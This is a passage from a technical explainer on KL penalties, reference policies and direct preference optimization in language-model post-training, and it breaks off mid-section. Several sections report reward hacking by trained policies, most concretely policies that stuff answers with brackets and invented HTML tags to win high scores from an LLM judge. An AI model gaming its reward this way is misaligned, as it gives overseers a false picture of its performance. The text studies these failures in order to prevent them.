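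Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled*, tested whether trained networks behave this way. They gave Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters artificial sequences of letters and used GRPO to reward any next letter from the right class, so several letters were equally correct. With a KL penalty, the log-odds between equally rewarded letters first overshot and then returned to their values under the reference policy. This took up to 1,000 steps when β was 0.3 or more, and up to 10,000 in a run with β at 0.04. Without the penalty, the log-odds grew ten to twenty times as large, and a tenfold increase turns a 70–30 split into 4,800 to 1.

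Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and found that GRPO without a penalty could make the policy choose the same letter in each class regardless of context. The change happened at a β between 0.003 and 0.02. The experiments used one-letter choices in synthetic data, and they say that nobody has measured the size of the effect in ordinary post-training.

The guarantee also covers only exact ties. A program that returns 1 or 0 often produces ties, but a learned reward model almost never gives two responses the same score, and a small β turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. The penalty therefore preserves variety best with rule-based rewards, the setting where developers are most likely to drop it.

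### Estimating the KL divergence from samples

Training software estimates the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy sampled. For each token, let u be the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's. Three estimators are in use:

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The first is the log-ratio from PPO's penalized reward. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The policy gives A a probability of 60%, and the reference policy gives it 30%.

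| Estimator | Value when the policy samples A | Value when it samples B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.69 | −0.56 | 0.192 |
| k₂ | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.207 |
| k₃ | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.192 |

The true KL divergence is 0.192 nats, so k₁ and k₃ are both correct on average. GRPO uses k₃ because it varies less between samples and, unlike k₁, is never negative.

A KL estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each token and how often the policy samples that token. PPO puts the estimate in the reward, where the software treats it as a fixed number, so the gradient includes only the second effect. GRPO puts the estimate in the loss and differentiates it, so the gradient includes only the first. For k₁, the first effect averages to zero, so putting k₁ in the reward gives the exact gradient.

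*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared four of these combinations by training Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with a rule-based reward. The table shows the results beside the gradients for the two-token example. A positive number means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy.

| Estimator and place | Pull when the policy chooses A 60% of the time | Pull at 90% | Result in training |
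|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.30 | 0.27 | |
| k₁ in the reward | 0.30 | 0.27 | Stable |
| k₁ in the loss | 0 | 0 | Unstable |
| k₃ in the reward | 0.00 | −0.33 | Collapse |
| k₃ in the loss | 0.30 | 0.60 | Stable |
| k₂ in the loss | 0.30 | 0.27 | Not tested |

With k₃ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference once the two are far enough apart. When the policy chooses token A 90% of the time, token B is seven times as likely under the reference policy as under the policy, so k₃ is 4.1 for B and only 0.4 for A. The larger penalty on B makes it even rarer, although the policy already chooses it too rarely. This probably explains the collapse.

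With k₁ in the loss, the penalty lowers the log-probability of every sampled token by the same amount. This acts like an arbitrary constant in the reward, so it adds noise without pulling the policy toward the reference. Shah and colleagues tried four values of β from 0.05 to 1, and training became unstable at two of them for Qwen and at three for Llama.

GRPO puts k₃ in the loss, which at least pulls the policy toward the reference. But like any estimator in the loss, it ignores how early tokens affect how far later ones drift. Shah and colleagues found that the exact version, k₁ in the reward, produced models that did better on mathematics and on college science questions that were not part of the training.

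The k₂ estimator of the KL divergence is slightly biased, but it has the right gradient for a single token. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore combines the value of k₃ with the gradient of k₂. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that k₂ was stable while k₃ caused gradient spikes. That paper uses the probabilities of whole sequences, so the ratio u can be very large. A log-probability difference of 10 nats makes u about 22,000, whereas the ratio for a single token is usually close to 1. This may be why k₃ caused problems there but not in the runs by Shah and colleagues.

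### Two programs, one set of weights

All these estimators rely on having the policy's correct probabilities. Most large runs use one program to generate responses quickly and another to train. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token.

The disagreement is usually small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found differences of up to 1.0 for a few extreme tokens, where one program assigned the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their subnetworks. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a tiny rounding difference can send a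 token to different subnetworks.

If a developer takes the policy's log-probabilities from the generation program and the reference policy's from the training program, the estimated KL divergence will be positive at the first step, even though the two models are identical and it should be zero. The estimate reflects differences between the two programs. At an average of 0.001 nats per token, the policy appears to have drifted by 10 nats over a 10,000-token response before any training has happened.

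The remedy is to run both models through the training program. The estimate is then zero at the first step, so checking for zero is a convenient way to test the software. A smaller error remains because the sampled tokens still come from the generation program's distribution, which makes k₁ and k₃ biased.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the mismatch also depends on the number format. It grows with response length in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, and is about 24 times smaller in FP16, which has less range but more precision. Sampling settings can also cause a mismatch. Top-p sampling, for example, excludes unlikely tokens, which makes the remaining ones more likely than they were under the model's original probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the generation program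 has to report the probabilities it actually used.

According to *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026), numerical mismatch can make training collapse. A developer who sees the KL divergence rise sharply should therefore check the software for a mismatch before looking for a fault in the reward model.

### Choosing β

A β that is too high limits how much the policy can learn. Suppose a correct answer has a reward of 1, a wrong one has 0, and the reference policy answers correctly 1% of the time. With β at 0.5, even the ideal policy is correct only 7% of the time. This rises to 60% at a β of 0.2 and 99.6% at 0.1. The same arithmetic applies to reward model errors, so lowering β to let the policy learn also lets it exploit any response that the reward model overrates.

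The right β depends on the scale of the reward, so Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL divergence and had the software adjust β to stay near it. This removes the dependence on scale, but the developer still has to pick the target.

Gao and colleagues tested how the KL penalty affects overoptimization, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. They found that at a given KL divergence from the reference policy, the gold reward was the same whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty made the gold reward level off earlier, much as stopping the run would have. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, probably because it discourages changes that don't increase that reward. This widened the gap between the two rewards, so they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

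They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO's own limit on the size of each update slows the growth of the KL divergence, and that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

If early stopping works as well as a penalty, a developer could drop the reference policy, save the policy being trained at regular intervals and keep the best version. Gao and colleagues could identify the best version with a gold reward model, but a developer in a real run would have to pay people to compare the saved versions. A penalty at least makes the run settle, although a badly chosen β makes it settle too close to the reference policy or too far from it.

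The KL divergence is also a crude measure of how much a policy's behaviour has changed. If the reference policy opens one response in twenty with "Certainly" and the trained policy always does, the divergence is 3 nats. But if a harmful kind of response rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the divergence is only 0.08 nats.

### A penalty too weak to matter

Many GRPO runs that keep the penalty use a β of 0.001. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether a penalty of that size stops a model from learning its own mistakes. A model often makes false statements while reasoning toward an answer. If the final answer is correct, a rule-based reward reinforces the entire response, including the false statements.

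In one experiment, researchers trained six open models from the Qwen3 and OLMo families on factual questions and used GPT-4.1 mini to extract false statements from responses with correct answers. They then turned each statement into a multiple-choice question and compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the update that rewarded it. Without a penalty, the rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. Models memorized false statements about as strongly when they had immediately retracted them as when they had not.

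Atmakuru and Goyal repeated the training on one of the two datasets with β at 0.001. The average increase fell from 5.66 to 5.14 points, though for one model it grew slightly. This small effect is unsurprising given how small the penalty is. If the log-probability of a false sentence rises by 5 nats, the penalty for that sentence is 0.005, while the reward for a correct answer is typically 1. The experiment is good evidence against relying on a β of 0.001, but they did not test a larger one.

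Even with a larger β, the penalty can at most stop false statements from becoming more common among correct answers. Making them rarer requires a reward that checks the reasoning. Without one, two responses with the same correct answer get the same reward, even if only one contains a false statement, so their relative odds under π* are the same as under the reference policy.

### Rewards with heavy tails

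The previous section's example of normally distributed errors was a mild case, since the gold reward kept rising with the proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty fails altogether for some distributions with heavy tails, where the chance of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above s is 1/s² for every s above 1. Training raises that chance to 1/s for one large value of s and changes nothing else.

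| s | Chance of a reward above s, reference policy | Same chance after training | Rise in average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | about 2 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | about 2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | about 2 | 0.00001 |

The average reward rises by 2 each time, but the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. If the extreme rewards are errors, the last policy in the table is no better than the reference policy. It differs only in giving one vastly overrated response in a million, which is enough to raise the average reward. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would need a KL divergence of at least 2 nats.

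When the reward has a heavy tail, the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy, Z(x), is infinite for every β. The ideal policy π* therefore does not exist, and changing β cannot fix this.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for errors that have light tails and are unrelated to quality. If true quality also has a light tail and no upper limit, lowering β can raise it arbitrarily high. They note that errors in practice probably depend on quality, so neither result settles what happens in an ordinary run.

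The available measurements are reassuring, since most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a Llama 7B chat model. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous.

The researchers also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, using an optimization method designed for attacking language models. The best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Results from two reward models may not hold for others, but these two showed no sign of the failure in the table.

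Bounding the reward of each response prevents the policy from reaching a high average reward through rare extreme responses while its KL divergence from the reference policy goes to zero. A checker that returns 0 or 1 bounds each reward automatically. Bounding only the average reward does not work, because the policy can still reach that bound through rare extreme responses.

### Moving the reference policy

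A fixed reference policy becomes outdated as the policy improves. The penalty for improvements made early in the run continues until the end and can grow until it outweighs any further gain in reward. A reference reset replaces the reference policy with a copy of the current policy, which returns the KL divergence to zero.

In theory, resetting the reference policy only weakens the penalty. If training reaches the ideal policy before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β), so four rounds with β at 0.1 lead to the same policy as one round at 0.025. Resets therefore carry the same danger as a lower β. In the earlier example, a flawed response rose from 1% to 60%. After a reset, the new reference policy would include that increase, and the next round would raise the response's probability to 99.6%.

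Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets do more than the theory predicts. They trained policies to summarize posts from the website Reddit, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. These are the shares of summaries that the gold model scored above the human-written ones:

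| Policy | GRPO with a fixed reference policy | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also tried a range of fixed β values for Pythia 1B, and none matched the resets. This agrees with the test of off-policy correction described earlier, in which moving the reference policy accounted for most of the gain. But on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty at only one of three model sizes.

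Some developers also update the reference policy during training to slow the policy's changes without tying it to its starting point. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) reduced the reward for a correct answer as the reasoning behind it got longer. A policy that adapts to this too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so they added a KL penalty and updated its reference policy periodically. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 7B's responses became 22% shorter at the same accuracy. They compared runs with and without the discount, so their results don't show how much updating the reference policy contributed.

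### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues think resets help because the gradient shrinks late in each round. In their Pythia 1B run, it rose sharply after every reset and shrank again once the reward had levelled off. As it shrank, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. They suggest that reward hacking often exploits sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to a response, such as odd formatting, produces a large jump in score. A small gradient is a sign that the policy is in a flatter region.

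Gradient regularization aims for flat ground directly by adding the squared size of the gradient to the loss. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary policy gradient on a batch of responses.
2. Shift the weights slightly along that gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again on the same responses.
4. Restore the weights and update them using both gradients. The difference between the two shows how to make the gradient smaller.

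The second gradient takes little time compared with generating text. In one setup, it lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generation took 7.4 seconds per step. The method needs no reference policy, which frees 2N bytes, but software that stores both gradients separately in 32-bit numbers needs another 4N bytes.

Ackermann and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 policies trained with no regularization, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularization alone. The first three rows show win rates on AlpacaFarm, judged by GPT-4.1 nano, and the others show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

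| Source of the reward | Policy | Before reinforcement learning | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
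| Rule-based checker | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

In the last row, the judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without regularization, Ackermann and colleagues found that policies filled their responses with brackets and invented HTML tags, which the judge scored highly. Accuracy for the 1.5B policy fell to 1.9%, far below where it started. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and gradient regularization did better still. In the 0.5B run, the gradient began to grow just as the hacking started, so its size might also help warn of hacking.

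The theory behind the method is weaker than these results. Its proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. The proof also assumes that similar responses deserve similar rewards, which can fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that gradient regularization could favour a flat region where the reward model is consistently wrong, although they did not see this happen. A reward model that overrates long answers of every kind seems a likely example, because its error changes only gradually with length. The largest policy they tested had 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether gradient regularization keeps its advantage over a KL penalty in much larger models.

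### Keeping the reference or dropping it

Dropping the penalty saves a forward pass in each iteration. With a 7B policy, it also frees 14 GB of memory, unless the policy trains through an adapter.

Li and colleagues write that most current recipes set β to zero, citing open systems for training reasoning models. Ackermann and colleagues give GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, two open model families from 2025, as examples of dropping the penalty for rule-based rewards. They say the developers of the Kimi models kept the penalty for stability.

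There is a good case for dropping the reference policy when a program checks the answers. A correct sum is correct however far the policy has moved from the reference policy, so the reference policy is largely unnecessary for keeping the reward accurate. A reward of 0 or 1 also can't have a heavy tail. The KL penalty can slow learning too. On GSM8K with a rule-based checker, it lowered the 0.5B policy's score by 8 percentage points, though it made almost no difference at 1.5B.

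The second purpose remains, because a checker scores all correct answers equally. A developer who wants varied solutions or readable reasoning has a reason to keep some penalty even when the reward is perfectly accurate. Shah and colleagues also found that a penalty helped stabilize asynchronous training, in which the policy learns from responses that its older versions generated.

The case for keeping the reference policy is much stronger when the reward is learned. The KL penalty beat training without regularization at all three sizes on AlpacaFarm, and the reference policy takes up little memory. Gao and colleagues' result is the main evidence against keeping it, but their alternative, stopping training at the right moment, requires a gold reward that developers don't have. Gradient regularization may be a better replacement, but the evidence so far comes from one group and small models.

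A language model that judges answers counts as a learned reward, even when it grades mathematics. Without regularization, the 1.5B policy reached 72.9% on GSM8K with a rule-based checker but 1.9% with a judge. The software computes the penalty separately for each response, so in runs that mix both kinds of reward, it can limit the penalty to responses that a model scores.

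## How direct preference optimization removes the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs with an ordinary classification loss. Training requires no separate reward model, critic or text generation, but still requires the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues derived the method in 2023 by rearranging the formula for the ideal policy π* to express the reward.

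### The reasons for removing it

Rafailov and colleagues call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure". A developer has to train several language models, sample from one of them throughout training, and tune many settings. They mention computational cost in general terms but give no figures for memory. They attribute the instability of actor-critic methods such as PPO to the missing normalization term.

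Later accounts give other reasons for removing the reward model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, stress that a separate reward model requires computation and high-quality preference data, and that PPO's critic takes extra memory. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, warn that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly affect the policy. Srivastava and Aggarwal present DPO as a way to address the instability of training separate reward and policy models.

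DPO saves memory, mostly by removing the critic rather than the reward model. It needs just as much labelling, because it learns from the same preference pairs a reward model would. It also doesn't correct bad labels, so if labellers favour long answers for no good reason, DPO trains that bias directly into the policy.

### Deriving the loss

RLHF starts with a reward and looks for the best policy. DPO asks the reverse question: for which reward would a given policy be the best one? The formula for the ideal policy was

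$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term can be computed from the probabilities that two language models assign to a response. The second term is impractical to compute because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response.

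Fortunately, the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. It appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log Z(x)$$

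The two β log Z(x) terms cancel, so the probability that people prefer y_w to y_l is

$$p(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Nobody knows π*, so DPO puts the policy being trained in its place and chooses the weights that make people's actual choices as probable as possible:

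$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is the loss for training a reward model, except that an implicit reward replaces the reward model's score. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference policy. The policy therefore also acts as the reward model, which explains the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The same steps work for rankings of more than two responses, using the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

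Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward in this form doesn't rule out any rewards that matter. Among all the rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has this form, the one for which Z(x) equals 1. Because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, the zero point is no longer arbitrary.

### One pair, worked through

In an example with one preference pair and β set to 0.1, the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the rejected one −50. After some training, the policy gives them −40 and −55.

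| Response | Log-probability, reference policy | Log-probability, policy | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | −42 | −40 | +2 | +0.2 |
| Rejected | −50 | −55 | −5 | −0.5 |

The first response's implicit reward is 0.7 higher than the second's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this difference corresponds to a 66.8% chance that a labeler prefers the first response, so the loss is −log 0.668 = 0.403.

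The gradient shows what the next update does with this pair:

$$\nabla\,\text{loss} = -\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The bracket raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it, σ(−0.7) = 0.332, sets how much this pair counts. Every pair starts with a margin of zero, a loss of 0.693 and a weight of 0.5. Had the policy moved the wrong way by the same amount, the weight would have risen to 0.668. Once the margin reaches 3, the weight is down to 0.047 and the pair hardly affects training.

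This weighting is necessary. Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without the weighting. On summarization, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. A log-probability has no lower limit, so without a weight that shrinks, the policy can keep reducing the loss by making rejected responses less likely.

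β determines how far the policy moves before the weight fades. A margin of 3 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 30 nats when β is 0.1, but by only 6 nats when β is 0.5. This is how DPO limits drift without ever calculating a KL divergence.

### What the equivalence to RLHF assumes

In theory, minimizing DPO's loss gives the same policy as training a reward model and then maximizing the KL-penalized reward. This equivalence requires people's choices to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which classical RLHF also assumes when it trains the reward model. If labelers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward fits their choices with either method.

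The proof also requires β to be positive and the reference policy to give every response a nonzero probability. Language models normally satisfy the second condition because their last layer never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero.

The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, but a real network can represent only some of them. When an exact fit is impossible, DPO and PPO reach different approximations, because DPO maximizes the fit to the labelled responses while PPO maximizes the penalized reward on responses sampled from the policy.

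The most demanding assumption is that the preference pairs cover all the responses that matter. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the data compare only the first two. DPO's loss constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of those two, so the loss is the same whether the policy produces the third 1% or 90% of the time. In RLHF, the reward model would give the third response some score, perhaps a bad one, and the KL penalty would apply to it like any other. DPO has nothing comparable for responses outside the data and relies on the network to generalize sensibly.

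Coverage is best when the preference pairs come from the reference policy. Many developers instead use public datasets of responses from another model. If that model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference policy. This brings the reference policy closer to the data, though it can't recover the distribution that the pairs came from.

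### What leaves memory and what stays

By the earlier byte count, PPO with four models of equal size takes 40N bytes. DPO keeps only the policy (18N) and the reference policy (2N), so it takes 20N. Of the 20N bytes saved, 18N come from removing the critic and 2N from removing the reward model.

GRPO has already dropped the critic, which leaves DPO much less to save:

| Set-up, all models at 7B | Bytes | Memory |
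|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40N | 280 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and a reference policy | 22N | 154 GB |
| DPO | 20N | 140 GB |
| DPO with reference log-probabilities computed in advance | 18N | 126 GB |
| DPO with a LoRA adapter | 2N plus the adapter | 16 GB |

In the last row, the policy and the reference policy share one full model. PPO with adapters and four separate models took 60 GB.

The memory saving grows with the size of the reward model. Training a 7B policy with a 70B critic and reward model takes 1,540 GB under PPO, while training the same policy takes 140 GB under DPO. But the developer loses whatever a 70B model would have detected in the responses, because DPO's implicit reward comes from two networks the size of the policy.

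DPO also removes generation from training, so it needs neither a KV cache nor the separate program that many large runs use to produce text. This eliminates the mismatches between that program's probabilities and the training program's. DPO also removes the reward model's own training run, which took time but wasn't part of the 40N of memory because it happened earlier.

### Two responses for every example

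Each DPO example contains two responses, and computing the gradient requires both. If a forward pass over one response is one unit of work, the policy's forward passes take two units, its backward passes four, and the reference policy's forward passes two. The total is eight units per pair, compared with three for fine-tuning on the preferred response alone. By the same count, PPO takes ten units per response. PPO's disadvantage in running time is usually greater than these counts suggest, because it has to generate responses one token at a time.

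Memory for activations also doubles, because a batch of 64 pairs contains 128 texts and the software normally keeps the activations of all the texts it processes together until the backward pass. The developer can reduce this memory use by putting fewer pairs on each GPU at a time and adding up the gradients, but training takes longer if the GPU then has too little work to do in parallel.

Processing the two responses separately can also reduce activation memory, because they affect each other only through the weight, 0.332 in the example. The software could compute the weight first without storing any activations, then run the forward and backward passes for one response at a time. This halves peak activation memory for a single pair but adds two forward passes, which raises the total compute from eight units to ten.

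### Computing the reference log-probabilities in advance

For each pair, DPO's loss uses the reference policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, which are −42 and −50 in the example. These numbers don't change during training because the reference policy is frozen and the dataset is fixed.

A developer can therefore run the reference policy over the whole dataset once, store the log-probabilities and remove the model from memory before training starts. The dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has 170,000 pairs, so storing two log-probabilities per pair at 4 bytes each takes about 1.4 MB. Their published code already allows this because its loss function takes the reference log-probabilities as an input. If training goes over the data three times, storing them also reduces the number of reference passes from three to one.

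Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) acknowledge in *SimPO* that DPO can be as memory-efficient as their reference-free method when the software runs the reference passes separately, but add that this was not standard practice.

The stored numbers are only right for the exact text and model that produced them. If the developer changes the prompt format or cuts long responses at a different length, the software has to compute them again. Numerical differences between the program that computes them and the program that trains the policy can also cause errors. An easy test is to check the loss before the first update. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, the loss should be 0.693 on every pair.

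Precomputing doesn't work when the policy generates new responses during training. In some versions of DPO, the policy generates a batch of responses, a person or a model labels them, and the policy trains on the new pairs. These responses don't exist before the run, so the reference policy has to process each batch as it arrives. Training also includes a generation step again, and if a reward model supplies the labels, the developer has to run three of PPO's four models. A run that resets its reference policy would also have to recompute the stored numbers after each reset.

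### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

For its film review experiment, "Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" fine-tuned GPT-2 large on IMDb reviews, then trained it to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier provided the gold reward and labelled six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings, so the labels had no human inconsistency. The paper compared all the methods over 22 runs, including four target KL divergences for PPO and four values of β for DPO, and measured the gold reward and KL divergence every 100 steps.

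DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, and it also beat a version of PPO that used the classifier itself as the reward. That version had no learned reward, so reward model errors can't explain the result, and PPO must have fallen short as an optimizer. The test therefore supports the claim that DPO is easier to optimize, at least for short texts and a small model. However, it covered few settings for each method, so more careful tuning might have helped PPO.

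The second test used Reddit posts and the human preferences that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. DPO and PPO both started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones and preferred DPO's 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token). At high temperatures, PPO's performance could drop to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither policy had trained on, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%.

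Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. With 272 responses, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so the lead is real but modest. On the same comparison, GPT-4 preferred DPO 54% of the time when its instructions called for a concise summary and 47% when they didn't. People agreed with one another on only 65% of these judgements, so no judge could have agreed with all of them.

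The dialogue test is the weakest comparison with PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available model that other developers had trained with PPO on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature that made it do better than the untuned Pythia 2.8B. They therefore used best-of-128 sampling from a fine-tuned model as a rough substitute for PPO. DPO did about as well or better, and it was the only method that improved on the dataset's preferred responses without sampling so many candidates for each prompt.

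Best-of-128 is a strong baseline, but unlike PPO it never updates the policy, and Gao and colleagues found that the two methods exploit a reward model at different rates. The failure of one downloaded model is also weak evidence of how a well-tuned PPO run could have performed. Later researchers took more care with PPO in their comparisons.

GPT-4 judged the dialogue responses and could miss serious errors. In one published example, it preferred a DPO response about the civil rights movement that described African Americans as the dominant racial group in the United States at the time. The other response had asked the user what the essay should be about.

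### Dropping the reference policy too

In 2024, two methods also removed the reference policy from the loss. Simply deleting π_ref from DPO's formula is equivalent to assuming a reference policy that gives all responses equal probability, but it makes response length a problem. Each extra token lowers a response's total log-probability, so a 500-token response nearly always has a much lower total than a 50-token one, whatever its quality. DPO removes most of this difference by subtracting the reference log-probability. The two newer methods instead use the average log-probability per token.

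Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a weakness of supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on preferred responses only and found that the log-probability of the rejected responses rose along with them. The loss rewards the model for imitating good answers but contains no penalty for bad ones. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a small penalty:

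$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(y_w) \;-\; w\,\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)} - \log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here log P(y) is the policy's average log-probability per token, and w is a weight between 0.1 and 0.25 in the ORPO paper's main runs. If the preferred response in the worked pair has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 50, the averages are −1.0 and −1.1, which makes P 0.37 and 0.33. The first part of the loss is 1.0. The second part is 0.62, or 0.06 after multiplying by a w of 0.1. ORPO therefore mostly trains the policy to imitate the preferred response, and only weakly trains it away from the rejected one. It combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one stage.

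On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, a Mistral 7B model trained with ORPO won 12.2% of the time. Zephyr β, a DPO-trained model built on the same base, won 11.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so the difference could be noise, and the two models were also trained on different data. On the smaller Phi-2, ORPO won 6.4% and DPO 0.8%. Hong and colleagues' DPO run on Llama 2 7B produced outputs that could not be evaluated. They count this in ORPO's favour, but DPO worked on comparable models elsewhere, so a fault in the set-up seems more likely.

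Meng and colleagues proposed simple preference optimization (SimPO), which stays closer to DPO. Its reward is the average log-probability per token times a constant s, and the preferred response has to lead by a target margin γ:

$$\text{loss}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{s}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \frac{s}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

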